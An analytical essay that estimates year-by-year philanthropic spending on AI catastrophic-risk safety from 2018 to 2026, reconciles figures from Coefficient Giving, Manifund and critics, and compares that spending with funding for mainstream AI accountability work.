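In early 2025 Open Philanthropy reported committing "roughly $50 million" to technical AI safety research during 2024. The later figure of $46 million appears to be a more exact version of this total. About $25 million of it paid for better tests of what AI agents can do, including whether they could help with a cyberattack or with creating a pandemic. The $168 million for 2024 also includes security and field-building, and that broader total roughly doubled to $351 million in 2025. Comparing the $351 million with the $50 million for technical safety research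 alone would wrongly give a sevenfold rise.

| Figure | Year | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| $46 million | 2024 | Technical safety research |
| $168 million | 2024 | Technical safety, security and field-building |
| $157 million | 2025 | Technical safety research, in more than 200 grants |
| $351 million | 2025 | Technical safety, security and field-building |
| $409 million | 2025 | Public grants from two funds, added up by Manifund |
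| Over $1 billion | 2025 | All causes, including global health and farm animals |

Manifund's $409 million is the sum of $324.3 million from Coefficient's AI fund and $85.0 million from its fund for catastrophic risks in general. An earlier version of the count rounded this to $400 million. The $58 million difference between Manifund's count and Coefficient's can't be attributed to the missing policy money alone, because the counts differ in other ways. Manifund includes everything in the general fund, some of which supports work on other catastrophes or on effective altruism as a whole.

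Manifund's count also misses some AI grants. Coefficient's database has generally left out money from donors other than Good Ventures. Those donors supplied about 15% of what Open Philanthropy raised or directed in 2024, and their giving more than doubled in 2025. If some of them funded AI safety, Coefficient could have included their money in its $351 million, but Manifund could not have seen it.

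Coefficient also invests in for-profit AI and biosecurity companies, and these investments could reach hundreds of millions of dollars by the end of 2027. In 2026, it explained that by default neither it nor Good Ventures keeps a stake in these companies. They donate the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation, partly so that nobody can accuse Coefficient of profiting from the AI policies it supports. The same money could therefore appear as AI safety spending in one record and as a gift to fight malaria in another. An AI total should count it once, as an investment, and a grants-only total should exclude it.

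### The other funders

Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* is the best list of the remaining funding. For funders that support several causes, it counts only AI safety spending. Many of its numbers are "best guesses based on public info". The figures below are from the November 1, 2026 version.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion |
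| OpenAI Foundation | None | $250 million |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
| Astralis Foundation | No figure | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million |
| Lightcone Commons | None | $45 million |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | About $15 million | $40 million |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million |
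| BlueDot Impact | None | $11 million |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | No figure | About $10 million |
| Manifund | $6 million | $8 million |
| Transformative AI Fund | $1.2 million | $4 million |
| **Sum** | **$566 million** | **$1.85 billion** |

The bulletin does not give totals. The figures in a version from the summer of 2026 added up to roughly $550 million for 2025 and $1.8 billion for 2026. The totals barely changed between versions because large changes in several rows happened to cancel out.

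The estimate of how much Longview would direct in 2026 fell from about $350 million in the summer version to $200 million in the November version. For the earlier figure, Manifund noted that the lifetime total on Longview's website had risen from $89 million at the end of 2025 to $266 million in June 2026, and the compiler doubled that $177 million increase to estimate the full year. The November figure is the target in some job advertisements that Longview has since taken down. It would mean that Longview directed only about $23 million after June, which seems unlikely, but the higher estimate depends on an unusually busy half-year repeating itself.

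The Survival and Flourishing Fund has better records because it publishes each recommendation. Its recommendations totaled $33 million in 2023, $41 million in 2024 and $35 million in 2025. Before its main round in 2026, it expected to give $14 million to $28 million, but it recommended more than $64 million. Within about two weeks, it lowered that figure by $1.4 million, to $63 million across 115 grants, and publicly withdrew one recommendation.

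Not all of this money is for AI. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* classified the 89 organizations in the 2025 round based on their websites and assigned 86% of about $34 million to AI, which reduces the fund's 2025 contribution to roughly $30 million. The method is crude because it classifies organizations rather than grants, but the correction is too small for this to matter much.

The total for Macroscopic, a Swiss nonprofit, needs a similar correction. Macroscopic plans to give up to $100 million in 2026, but that figure appears to include its funding for animal welfare and work on democracy. Schmidt Sciences, which Eric and Wendy Schmidt fund, has a large AI portfolio that mostly supports beneficial uses and faster progress. Only its safety program, which made 27 grants worth $10 million in 2025, belongs here.

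The newer funders' spending is harder to check. Astralis pools money from more than a dozen donors and concentrates on Europe and Asia. It had "mobilized" more than $60 million by August 2026, which may include money raised but not yet granted. Lightcone Commons, which helps donors choose grants together, expects its first round to total about $45 million, but it had not published a list of recipients by November 1. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, which fills urgent gaps, reports having raised more than $30 million since 2023. Manifund's database lists an estimated $25 million in giving by the fund in 2026, well below the $40 million in the bulletin, and most of that estimate is a lump sum without individual grants listed.

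### Correcting for regranting

The bulletin acknowledges that some dollars appear in two rows. BlueDot's $11 million in grants probably comes out of the $25.6 million that Coefficient gave it in 2025. The tactical fund made some of its grants through Manifund ($1.75 million in 2025 and $2.8 million in the first ten months of 2026), and those sums count toward both funders. The Long-Term Future Fund, which the Transformative AI Fund replaced, put about $2 million into the first round of Lightcone Commons.

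Removing these overlaps lowers the 2025 sum by less than $2 million and the 2026 sum by about $16 million. Moskovitz is also personally providing $29 million of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main round and planned to put about $5 million into the first Lightcone round. If Coefficient includes those gifts in its $1 billion, removing them would subtract about another $34 million.

The known overlaps total about $50 million at most, or less than 3% of the 2026 sum. Others may exist, for instance if Longview and Coefficient advise the same donor and both take credit for a grant. But the compiler was probably right that double counting does not change the overall picture. When Manifund revised its estimate for Longview, the 2026 sum changed by $150 million, three times as much as all the known overlaps.

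### Does the OpenAI Foundation belong here?

The OpenAI Foundation's $250 million is the second-largest entry for 2026, and without it the corrected sum falls to about $1.59 billion. The figure is a guess that Manifund extrapolated from the foundation's statement in June that it was finalizing more than $130 million in grants for AI resilience. As of November 1, the foundation had not published a list of these grants.

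Under the purpose-based rule, the source of the money is no reason to exclude the foundation's grants. The foundation is a nonprofit that funds outside organizations, and a grant to test models for dangerous abilities has the same purpose whoever pays for it. Some observers would still exclude the foundation because its wealth comes from OpenAI, one of the companies whose products worry this field. Some funders avoid such money. Astralis, for example, accepts no donations from major AI companies or their employees. It therefore makes sense to list the foundation separately, so that readers who care about independence can subtract its grants.

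The program's scope is a bigger obstacle, because "AI resilience" covers model safety, AI's effects on young people, and defenses against biological and cyber attacks. Grants on model safety would usually fit even a narrow count of catastrophic-risk work. Defenses against biological attack would fit if the project deals with attackers who use AI, but general pandemic preparation would not. Work on young people is closer to accountability. The foundation is also developing a separate program on AI's economic effects, which could include a good deal of labor research. Until the foundation names the recipients, the whole $250 million belongs only in a high estimate.

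*AI safety philanthropic capital* models the foundation's stake together with the wealth of the founders of Anthropic, another AI company. It starts from $310.7 billion in assets and estimates that $6.84 billion a year, or about 2%, would go to AI safety in a strict sense, after allowing for what the owners can sell, how much they pay out and which causes they choose. Some forecasts instead treat the foundation's entire stake as money for AI safety. None of the $6.84 billion is in the grant totals for 2026.

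### Earlier tallies

The first detailed count, AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017), estimated spending of $1.75 million in 2014, $3.3 million in 2015 and $6.6 million in 2016. In February 2017 it forecast $10.5 million for that year, which it called "a very loose guess". Later writers have sometimes quoted this forecast as $9 million.

This tally differs from Coefficient's totals. It adds up the budgets of organizations working to reduce existential risk from AI, in the year they did the work. It counts safety researchers at companies at roughly $300,000 each and excludes anyone working on near-term AI policy. When a researcher moved from a nonprofit to Google DeepMind, measured spending on their work could rise about tenfold, even if the work was similar.

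AI Impacts also spread the Future of Life Institute's 2015 grants over later years, with 37% in 2016, 31% in 2017 and the rest afterward, to avoid counting money before it was spent. It mentioned the MIT Media Lab's new $27 million center as a possible source of further money. That center, the Ethics and Governance of AI Initiative, turned out to be an accountability program.

The next tally, *How are resources in effective altruism allocated across issues?* (2021) by the career-advice group 80,000 Hours, estimated spending on the field at $40 million a year as of 2019. The researcher averaged Open Philanthropy's grants in each area over 2017 to 2019, made small adjustments and added a guess for other donors. The guess was $30 million a year for all work on the long-term future and on building the effective altruism movement, of which AI received an unstated share. AI accounted for about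 a tenth of the tally's $416 million total for effective altruism.

By 2023, public grant records were good enough to count spending with fewer guesses. They show about $46 million for AI safety from Open Philanthropy, $30 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and $4 million from the Long-Term Future Fund, or about $80 million in total. The Long-Term Future Fund received $3.1 million from Open Philanthropy that year, so a careful count would subtract that amount to avoid including it twice.

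Some overviews of 2023 spending also include money that was not philanthropy. Four AI companies, for example, may have spent $32 million on their safety teams, with a plausible range of $19 million to $54 million because the number of researchers and their pay are both estimates. The US National Science Foundation planned $20 million in safety grants over two years, but $5 million of that came from Open Philanthropy, so adding the full program would count that $5 million twice. Including company and government money makes sense for measuring how much work the field does, but a comparison with mainstream foundations would then also need to include company and government spending on AI ethics.

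### The $55 million grant

In January 2019 Open Philanthropy committed $55 million over five years to launch the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University. This one grant is larger than the $40 million that 80,000 Hours gives for the entire field in 2019. Neither figure has to be wrong, because the answer depends on how the estimator dates the grant:

| Method | Counted for 2019 |
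|---|---|
| Year of approval | $55 million |
| Average of grants made in 2017, 2018 and 2019 | $18.3 million |
| Spread over the grant's five years | $11 million |

80,000 Hours used the second method because Open Philanthropy's grants are large, irregular and often last three years or more. If its small adjustments did not affect the Georgetown grant, that grant accounted for $18.3 million of the $40 million, leaving about $22 million for everything else. Counting the grant in full would raise the 2019 total to about $77 million. A chart that used this total for 2019 and an average for 2018 would show a jump caused mostly by the change in method.

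It is also debatable whether the grant was for catastrophic risk. The center analyzes security and new technology, and its first staff included specialists on Chinese science and national security law. Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* lists the grant under potential risks from advanced AI, and its main argument concerns accidents and arms races that policymakers might overlook while pursuing technological superiority. That is a catastrophic-risk purpose, but a think tank also answers its audience's questions, many of which concern competition with China, export controls or the supply of engineers. A broad count should include the center, but a strict coder could reasonably leave it out of a narrow one.

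Good Ventures' *Center for Security and Emerging Technology — General Support* records another $8 million in January 2021, and its *Center for Security and Emerging Technology — General Support (August 2021)* adds $38.9 million over three years. With the earlier grant, the total is almost $102 million, close to a third of the $330 million that Campos and Schiff report for Open Philanthropy's AI risk grants by 2023.

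### The critics' totals

Critics of the field have published much larger figures. The best known come from Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a scholar of technology culture who maps the organizations that warn about catastrophic AI risk. In November, Fortune (2025) reported Weiss-Blatt's estimate that a few donors, including Moskovitz, Tallinn, the cryptocurrency developer Vitalik Buterin and Sam Bankman-Fried, had put more than $1 billion into the issue.

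That estimate is plausible as a total for the field's whole history. Campos and Schiff's $330 million and Coefficient's figures for 2024 and 2025 add up to $849 million. The Survival and Flourishing Fund had organized about $152 million in gifts by the end of 2025, perhaps $130 million of it for AI, and Longview reported $89 million. The total is nearly $1.1 billion, not counting money from Buterin or Bankman-Fried. Some of Longview's money may also be counted in the other figures.

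In October 2026 Weiss-Blatt raised the total to $2.879 billion. This figure combines grants already made, transfers between affiliated organizations, and projections of future giving. An estimator would normally keep these separate. Including the transfers counts some dollars twice. The projections are probably the larger problem, because the total grew by as much as $1.9 billion in eleven months, about as much as Manifund expects all the funders on its list to give in total in 2026. Adding Manifund's forecast to the $1.1 billion gives roughly $2.9 billion. The match may be a coincidence, but it shows how much of such a total can be money that funders had only planned to give.

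Gifts that recipients save and spend over time are also hard to assign to a single year. Buterin's 2021 donation of cryptocurrency to the Future of Life Institute was worth about $665 million, more than all of Coefficient's AI commitments for 2024 and 2025 combined. Counting it all in 2021 would make that year look like the peak of the field's funding until 2026. Counting what the institute spends each year is more accurate, because it has been spending the money gradually, partly through its own grants.

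Weiss-Blatt's $2.879 billion is a reasonable rough upper limit on what donors have given and planned to give since the field began. It is not an annual figure, and dividing it by the age of the field would not produce one, because most of the money dates from 2025 and 2026. The underlying map of organizations can help researchers find grants that the funders' own databases omit.

The Bull Moose Project, a right-wing American advocacy group, says in *The $43 Billion Machine* that effective altruist donors and people linked to Anthropic have "deployed" $5.9 billion. This figure overstates spending on AI because it includes $3.9 billion in grants from Coefficient Giving, which is Coefficient's giving to every cause. Much of that went to malaria nets, vaccines, farm animals and campaigns for more housing. Coefficient's AI commitments through 2025 were about $849 million, a little over a fifth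 of the $3.9 billion. Counting only those commitments would cut the Bull Moose Project's total to about $2.85 billion.

The remaining $2 billion would need the same sorting. The donors include Reid Hoffman, who gave $10 million to the Ethics and Governance of AI Initiative, and Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix. The report also covers $611 million in political donations. If the $5.9 billion includes that money, removing it would leave about $2.2 billion, some of which is probably for causes unrelated to AI. The headline figure of $43 billion also includes $37.8 billion in pledges, largely from Anthropic's founders, who have not yet turned their shares into grants.

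Other descriptions of the total are even less accurate. When the Bull Moose Project announced its report, it described $6 billion spent "in support of Democrats and left-wing causes". The New York Post, as quoted in Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing*, used the $5.9 billion to show that AI "doomers have been spending a fortune". The total includes money for malaria nets, which fits neither description. It is a fair measure of how much this set of donors has given away for all purposes, but it shows very little about spending on AI.

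### Estimates by year

The estimates below count commitments where possible. The low figures rely on narrower definitions and better records, and the high figures include borderline work and funders' forecasts.

The high estimate for 2018 is the $40 million average from 80,000 Hours, which covers the years on either side. The low estimate is that average minus the Georgetown center's $18.3 million share, because Open Philanthropy did not approve the center's grant until 2019.

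No one has published a comparable total for 2021, so the estimates here start from the growth in Open Philanthropy's cumulative giving. Herzog and colleagues found $167 million in AI-related grants by early 2021, including $128 million in the AI risk program, and Campos and Schiff report $330 million by 2023. The growth was between $54 million and $101 million a year, depending on which 2021 figure is comparable to the 2023 total and whether the growth took two years or three. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's lifetime total implies that it gave about $11 million a year from 2019 to 2022. The low estimate includes the AI share of the fund's giving but subtracts $16 million a year for the Georgetown center. The high estimate keeps the center's funding and adds nearly $20 million that two cryptocurrency donors gave to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2021.

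The low estimate for 2023 is the $80 million from the grant databases. The high estimate starts with Coefficient's 2024 figure of $168 million, which I use as an upper limit for 2023 because I would otherwise be guessing. It then adds $33 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and about $10 million from smaller funders.

The low estimate for 2025 starts with Coefficient's $351 million and adds only funders whose individual grants Manifund could count. It includes only the AI share of the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The high estimate uses Manifund's sum for all funders, removes the overlap and adds $20 million for Astralis, which gave a little over $30 million in its first 18 months.

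The low estimate for 2026 starts with Coefficient's figure of $1 billion, minus the $52 million that Resolution will receive only if it meets certain conditions. It adds the AI share of Tallinn's gifts through the Survival and Flourishing Fund and about $5 million from Manifund. The high estimate is the bulletin's corrected sum, including the OpenAI Foundation.

If Coefficient's commitments were spread over two years, both estimates would be about $90 million lower for 2025 and $325 million lower for 2026. All figures are rounded to the nearest $5 million.

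| Year | Low estimate | High estimate | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | $20 million | $40 million | A three-year average |
| 2021 | $50 million | $130 million | Growth in cumulative totals (inference) |
| 2023 | $80 million | $210 million | Grant databases; the high figure is inference |
| 2025 | $395 million | $585 million | Funders' totals and grant databases |
| 2026 | $980 million | $1,835 million | Mostly funders' forecasts |

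## How the balance shifted from 2018 to 2026

From 2018 to 2023, catastrophic-risk funders probably gave two to three dollars for every dollar that mainstream foundations gave to AI accountability, though the two groups may have given about the same amount, depending on what one counts. The ratio rose to about 8 to 1 in 2025 and could reach 18 to 1 in 2026. Since 2025, catastrophic-risk funders have given more under any reasonable definition.

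### Calculating the ratio

Each group has a low and a high estimate for each year, so several ratios are possible. For 2025, dividing the low estimate for catastrophic risk ($395 million) by the high estimate for accountability ($90 million) gives the smallest ratio, 4.4 to 1. Dividing the high estimate for catastrophic risk ($585 million) by the low estimate for accountability ($30 million) gives the largest, 19.5 to 1. The central case uses the midpoint of each range, $490 million and $60 million, which gives 8.2 to 1.

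| Year | Catastrophic risk | Accountability | Smallest ratio | Central case | Largest ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | $20–40 million | $10–20 million | 1.0 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| 2021 | $50–130 million | $20–45 million | 1.1 | 2.8 | 6.5 |
| 2023 | $80–210 million | $30–85 million | 0.9 | 2.5 | 7.0 |
| 2025 | $395–585 million | $30–90 million | 4.4 | 8.2 | 19.5 |
| 2026 | $980–1,835 million | $40–120 million | 8.2 | 17.6 | 45.9 |

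The true figure could be anywhere in each range, so the central case is only a convenient summary. The extremes are less likely, since they combine a strict count of one group with a generous count of the other. Dividing the two low estimates gives 13 to 1 for 2025 and about 25 to 1 for 2026, while dividing the two high estimates gives 6.5 to 1 and about 15 to 1. The same method gives between 2 and 3 to 1 for each of the three earlier years, though those ratios are rough because the accountability estimates behind them are mostly inference.

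The balance could look quite different in the years missing from the table. Open Philanthropy's AI risk grants fell from $63 million in 2019 to $15 million in 2020, mainly because the $55 million Georgetown grant counted in full toward 2019. The Survival and Flourishing Fund gave about $11 million in 2020, so the two largest catastrophic-risk funders together gave roughly $26 million, which mainstream foundations may well have matched.

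### Which choices matter most

A rough comparison for 2026 puts catastrophic-risk funding at about $1.8 billion, the corrected sum of Manifund's figures, and accountability funding at $100 million, the annual amount implied by Humanity AI's pledge. The ratio is 18 to 1, but it omits every accountability funder outside the Humanity AI coalition. Adding all $75.8 million that the McGovern Foundation gave in 2025 to the accountability side lowers the ratio to about 10 to 1.

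Some accountability funders are outside both. Allowing $10 million for foundations such as Knight and Hewlett brings the ratio to 9.7 to 1. Open Society and three other members of the 2023 coalition did not join Humanity AI as founders. If the 2023 coalition's ten members contributed equally to its $200 million over three years, these four would add about $27 million a year, and the ratio would then be 8.5 to 1.

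The next table starts again from 18 to 1 and makes one change at a time.

| Change | Effect on the totals | New ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Count all of McGovern's giving, including AI for good | Adds $75.8 million to accountability | 10.2 |
| Spread Coefficient's commitments over two years | Removes $325 million from catastrophic risk | 14.8 |
| Leave out the OpenAI Foundation | Removes $250 million from catastrophic risk | 15.5 |
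| Count more general support | Not known; $16 million more for accountability, for example | 15.5 |

How AI-for-good grants are classified affects the ratio most, and it matters in earlier years too. The Patrick J. McGovern Foundation says it has granted $500 million over the past decade. Its *Foundation awards $66.4 million to advance AI and data solutions* (2023) announced support for 148 organizations. Counting all $66.4 million as accountability spending would lower the central ratio for 2023 from 2.5:1 to about 1.25:1.

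That would be hard to justify. McGovern's recent grantees include Digital Green, which uses AI to advise farmers, and Direct Relief, which Devex reports is using machine learning to improve forecasts for humanitarian medical aid. Neither project examines or governs AI. An estimator who included them would also have to include much larger gifts from technology donors, and the total would no longer measure spending on AI's dangers. Eric and Wendy Schmidt, for example, committed $125 million to AI research and announced a $148 million program to help postdoctoral researchers apply AI in science and engineering, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy.

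Spreading Coefficient's grants over time has a smaller effect, although the two-year term is an assumption. Longer grants would lower the 2026 figure further.

The OpenAI Foundation could affect either total. Its *Update on the People-First AI Fund* reports $40.5 million in unrestricted grants to 208 community organizations in December 2025 and another $50 million set aside for 2026. Manifund's bulletin lists nothing from the foundation for 2025 because it covers only AI safety. Most of the community money seems to be AI for good or general help for local nonprofits, so it belongs in neither total. But excluding the foundation's $250 million from catastrophic risk and counting the $50 million as accountability would give a ratio of about 10 to 1, nearly the same as including all of McGovern's giving.

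The choice about general support is the hardest to rank because nobody has published a total for grants to groups that do some work on AI. The $16 million in the table equals eight grants of $2 million, and mainstream foundations could easily give that much to civil-rights and labor groups with AI projects. If they do, this choice matters about as much as the one about the OpenAI Foundation. Matching the effect of McGovern's giving would take about $76 million.

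Whether to count projected spending or only traceable grants could affect the ratio more than all of these choices. Humanity AI's $100 million is a fifth of a pledge, and only about $18 million in grants from its pooled fund and MacArthur appears in public announcements. Dividing $1.8 billion by $18 million gives 100 to 1, but this compares a forecast for one group with traceable grants for the other. A fairer comparison uses the roughly $527 million in public records for Coefficient in 2026 and gives 29 to 1. Even this probably overstates the gap, since the other members of Humanity AI have not published a combined list of their grants.

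Catastrophic-risk funders remain ahead in 2026 even if every doubtful choice favors the mainstream foundations. With all four changes in the table made and the outside funders added, the totals are $1,225 million for catastrophic risk and about $229 million for accountability, a ratio of more than 5 to 1. The result for 2025 is almost as secure. Spreading Coefficient's grants lowers the low estimate for catastrophic risk to $305 million, while adding all of McGovern's giving and the OpenAI Foundation's community grants raises the high estimate for accountability to only about $195 million.

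Spending by the two groups was much closer in the earlier years. The smallest ratio is exactly 1 to 1 for 2018, barely above that for 2021 and slightly below it for 2023. Catastrophic-risk funders probably gave more in all three years, but dating grants or handling general support differently could reverse the order.

### The FTX Future Fund

The first event that might have changed the balance was the launch of the FTX Future Fund in February 2022. Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, financed the fund, which supported work on the long-term future, including AI safety and biosecurity. It aimed to award at least $100 million, and up to $1 billion, in its first year. By September 1 it reported $160 million in awards, according to Fortune (2022). The Effective Altruism Forum's reference entry *Future Fund* puts its grants at around $100 million, but cites an update from June.

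Only part of this was for AI. One of the larger awards, $10 million, went to HelixNano, a vaccine startup. The fund's grants database lists about $32 million for AI safety through August, including $5 million for Ought, a nonprofit that was building an AI research assistant. If $160 million is the right total for all causes, AI safety received about a fifth.

FTX filed for bankruptcy on November 11, 2022, and the fund shut down. Some recipients had to return money they had received in the preceding months, so even the $32 million may overstate what AI safety groups kept. Open Philanthropy later gave $753,162 to help individual grantees change careers. That was a small part of what the fund had been giving, but Open Philanthropy also supported some of the affected organizations through other grants.

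The fund probably raised the ratio in 2022, and its collapse helps explain why the ratio was no higher in 2023 than in 2021. Another $32 million in 2023 would have raised that year's central ratio from 2.5 to about 3 to 1. If the fund had given $1 billion that year, the most it planned, with a fifth going to AI, the extra $200 million would have raised the ratio to 6 to 1. But its collapse cannot explain the growth in 2025, because most of that money came from Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, who were already the field's largest donors.

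### Chatbots and the foundation pledges

OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, less than three weeks after FTX filed for bankruptcy. The two events could have pushed catastrophic-risk funding in opposite directions, and annual totals cannot separate their effects. But grant records show no immediate surge after ChatGPT's release in money from Open Philanthropy, which gave about $46 million for AI safety in 2023 and a similar amount for technical safety research in 2024.

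A lack of money does not seem to have been the obstacle. In *Predicting Open Phil grants*, Charles Dillon, a volunteer for the research group Rethink Priorities, calculated that Open Philanthropy had given $298 million across all causes in 2019 and $271 million in 2020. Each year's total was just over 1% of what Moskovitz and Tuna were worth by 2021, and they intended to give away their fortunes during their lifetimes.

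A shortage of staff is a better explanation. In a 2023 hiring announcement, *New roles on my team*, an Open Philanthropy grantmaker said technical safety giving was far below where it should eventually settle. Peter Favaloro, who also worked on those grants, later agreed that a lack of grantmakers had held back spending for a year or two, partly because people with the right technical background were hard to hire. He added that the team was "somewhat surprised" by how few excellent projects were ready for funding. Public interest in chatbots may have drawn more researchers into the field, but recruiting them and setting up new organizations takes time.

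The timing fits the mainstream foundations a little better. The ten-foundation pledge came in November 2023, eleven months after ChatGPT, and McGovern's 2023 announcement also referred to the year since generative AI reached the public. But McGovern had already committed $40 million in 2021, and most or all of the $200 million pledge was money the foundations had already given or planned to give. Chatbots may explain why the foundations made a joint announcement in 2023, but not much of the spending behind it.

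The annual estimates cannot show whether the 2023 pledge led to more giving. The 2023 and 2025 estimates use the same $200 million, so they would be nearly flat even if some foundations had expanded their AI work in between. But to hold the ratio at 2.5 to 1 in 2025, accountability grants would have had to reach about $196 million, more than twice the high estimate.

Humanity AI came too late to affect 2025 much. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported its launch in mid-October, and the MacArthur Foundation expected members to start making aligned grants that fall and the pooled fund to start in 2026. The coalition could make a difference this year, but even if it gave the full $100 million and every other accountability funder gave as much as it did in 2025, the ratio would still rise because Coefficient's giving is growing so quickly.

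### Why Coefficient's giving rose

Coefficient's commitments to technical AI safety, security and field-building doubled in 2025 and are on track to almost triple in 2026. Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* was an early sign of this growth. It planned to spend roughly $40 million over five months, nearly as much as Open Philanthropy had committed to technical safety research in all of 2024, and substantially more if it attracted enough good applications. Individual grants also grew later in the year. Redwood Research received $36 million in November, according to Smith, or about a tenth of the year's $351 million.

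One of the two main reasons Coefficient Giving gave in September 2026 for moving faster is that many experts now expect transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society profoundly, to arrive sooner than they did before. If it arrives within a few years, money for safety research has to reach people soon to be of much use. The head of Coefficient's AI and biosecurity work also cites the rise of AI agents that write code and the revenue growth of leading AI companies.

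The other reason Coefficient is increasing its grants is that it expects a wave of new donors. Organizations need time to hire and plan, so Coefficient argues that money they receive now is worth more than money they receive in two years. It hopes that building up the field early will give future donors more good projects to fund.

Both reasons fit the dates, but shorter timelines seem more important for 2025, because the prediction that AI company listings would create a new class of donors only spread widely in 2026, after the first doubling. In March 2026, Coefficient Giving wrote of an AI boom "poised to drive a surge of new philanthropy", so the expectation of new donors could have influenced most of this year's decisions. In its letter that month, Coefficient Giving also said that Good Ventures was eager to give faster and that some of the good opportunities it was finding were the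 result of earlier hiring.

Changes in how Coefficient works also contributed. Under its new approval rules, a typical grant needs the consent of only one person besides the lead investigator. Coefficient approved the $10 million for the mathematicians' institute 12 days after the first conversation. It also became much more willing to make large grants. Most of the grants over $20 million that it has made for global catastrophic risks date from 2026.

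Motives alone do not explain the timing. In 2015, Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient, already thought advanced AI might be extremely dangerous and had access to far more money than it was spending. By 2025 it had more grantmakers and a larger field to fund, and in 2026 it had a faster approval process. Shorter timelines gave it a reason to use this added capacity. Coefficient says staff time is still the main limit, which suggests that its giving could rise further if it hires more people.

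### How far forecasters missed

Forecasters did not expect this growth. In July 2021, the prediction site Metaculus opened Dillon's question about grants in 2025, *How much money will Open Philanthropy grant towards AI risk reduction* (2021). When it closed on May 31, 2025, the 23 forecasters' combined median was $75.5 million, with a middle range of $45.7 million to $119.1 million and a 1% chance of more than $1 billion.

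How much the forecasters underestimated spending depends on which grants are counted. The forecasting question covers only AI risk reduction, and Dillon's analysis of the forecasts took its past figures from Open Philanthropy's grants database. The closest match for 2025 is therefore probably the $324.3 million in public grants from Coefficient's AI fund, a little over four times the median forecast. The broader totals of $351 million and $409 million would make the error larger. Even the narrowest figure, $157 million for technical safety research, is about double the median and well above the forecasters' middle range.

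The median forecast on Metaculus barely changed for years. It was $64 million soon after the question opened and $64.9 million in March 2025, after Open Philanthropy had opened its $40 million call. That call alone could have accounted for more than half of the predicted total for the year.

A small group of forecasters made these predictions, and some may not have returned to update them. They also lacked Coefficient's broader $168 million figure for 2024, which it did not publish until September 2026. The roughly $50 million it reported in early 2025 covered only technical safety research. The forecast is therefore better evidence of what interested outsiders expected than of what a well-informed analyst could have predicted.

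Forecasters seem to have underestimated AI's share of the money more than the total. In a companion question, Metaculus' *How much money will Open Philanthropy grant in 2025?* (2021), the median forecast for all causes was $606 million. The actual figure was a little over $1 billion, near the top of the forecasters' middle range. Forecasters were too low by a factor of less than two for all giving, compared with about four for AI.

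Forecasters also predicted a median of $142 million in AI risk grants for 2030, with a middle range of $64.2 million to $395 million. Coefficient passed that median five years early. In August 2026 alone, it committed $352 million to technical safety, security and field-building, close to the top of the range for all of 2030.

### Money expected from AI company shares

Anthropic listed its shares on November 19, 2026, at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, according to KQED's *Anthropic's Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall* (Pollard, 2026). The company's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity. Pollard values those pledges at $112 billion at the offering price, about 60 times the high estimate for catastrophic-risk giving in 2026. The pledged money belongs in the annual estimates only once a donor approves a grant to a named recipient.

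Employees could also give large sums, although many cannot sell or donate most of their shares until next spring. Anthropic matches employees' gifts of equity with more shares. *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026) reports that the program for early hires gave three shares for each one donated, and that the company says about half its employees take part in matching. Some of these gifts go into donor-advised funds, where the money can wait before reaching a nonprofit, so an estimate should count only the grants those funds later make.

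Anthropic also plans to put 5% of its shares into a public benefit fund, which would be worth $75 billion at the listing valuation, but shareholders still have to approve it. *Anthropic expands AI support for nonprofits* (Gamboa, 2026) reports that the fund could give money directly to people harmed by AI as well as to nonprofits. Olson adds that the company intends to keep its AI safety research in-house and use the fund for other giving, possibly including help with AI's effects on jobs. Much of this money may therefore never count as catastrophic-risk philanthropy.

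The best-known forecast for the new donors as a whole comes from Nan Ransohoff, who works on public goods at the payments company Stripe. In May 2026 she estimated that the Anthropic and OpenAI listings would create $370 billion in philanthropic assets. Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, told Smith that if donors spent 10% of those assets a year, they would give "$40-ish billion" annually, or four to five times what the Gates Foundation spends. The exact figure is $37 billion, which Pollard attributes to Ransohoff. Berger said Coefficient had "basically no idea" how much of the money it would handle.

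The 10% rate is about twice the share of investment assets that private foundations in the United States generally have to pay out each year, and individual donors have no such requirement. At 5%, Ransohoff's assets would produce $18.5 billion a year. The historian Benjamin Soskis told Pollard that few technology executives have managed to give away their fortunes, though he thinks AI donors may feel more urgency. A fall in AI share prices would also shrink the assets. *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (Chen, 2026) raises this risk for safety funders in particular.

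Only part of any new giving would go to work on AI. Pollard describes donors and nonprofits hoping for more money for global health and animal welfare, and one Anthropic co-founder plans to support a US government savings program for children. In July, Coefficient raised its commitment to GiveWell, which directs money mainly to global health, to $1 billion. The Against Malaria Foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026) announced that Coefficient's gains from AI startups would also pay for mosquito nets.

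Even 1% of $40 billion would be $400 million, about the same as the low estimate for all catastrophic-risk giving in 2025. About a third of Coefficient's 2025 giving went to technical AI safety, security and field-building, and about half of its 2026 giving is likely to. If all the new donors followed the lower share, catastrophic-risk work would receive about $13 billion a year, but Coefficient's split is a poor guide to what other donors will do. The more detailed model of Anthropic's founders and the OpenAI Foundation, which allows for their other interests, produced an estimate of $6.84 billion.

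The new money could also shrink the gap. If 1% of the $40 billion went to accountability work, that would be $400 million, more than three times the high estimate for mainstream foundations in 2026. Anthropic's interest in the labor market makes some giving of this kind plausible, although direct payments to workers who lose their jobs would count as relief rather than accountability work.

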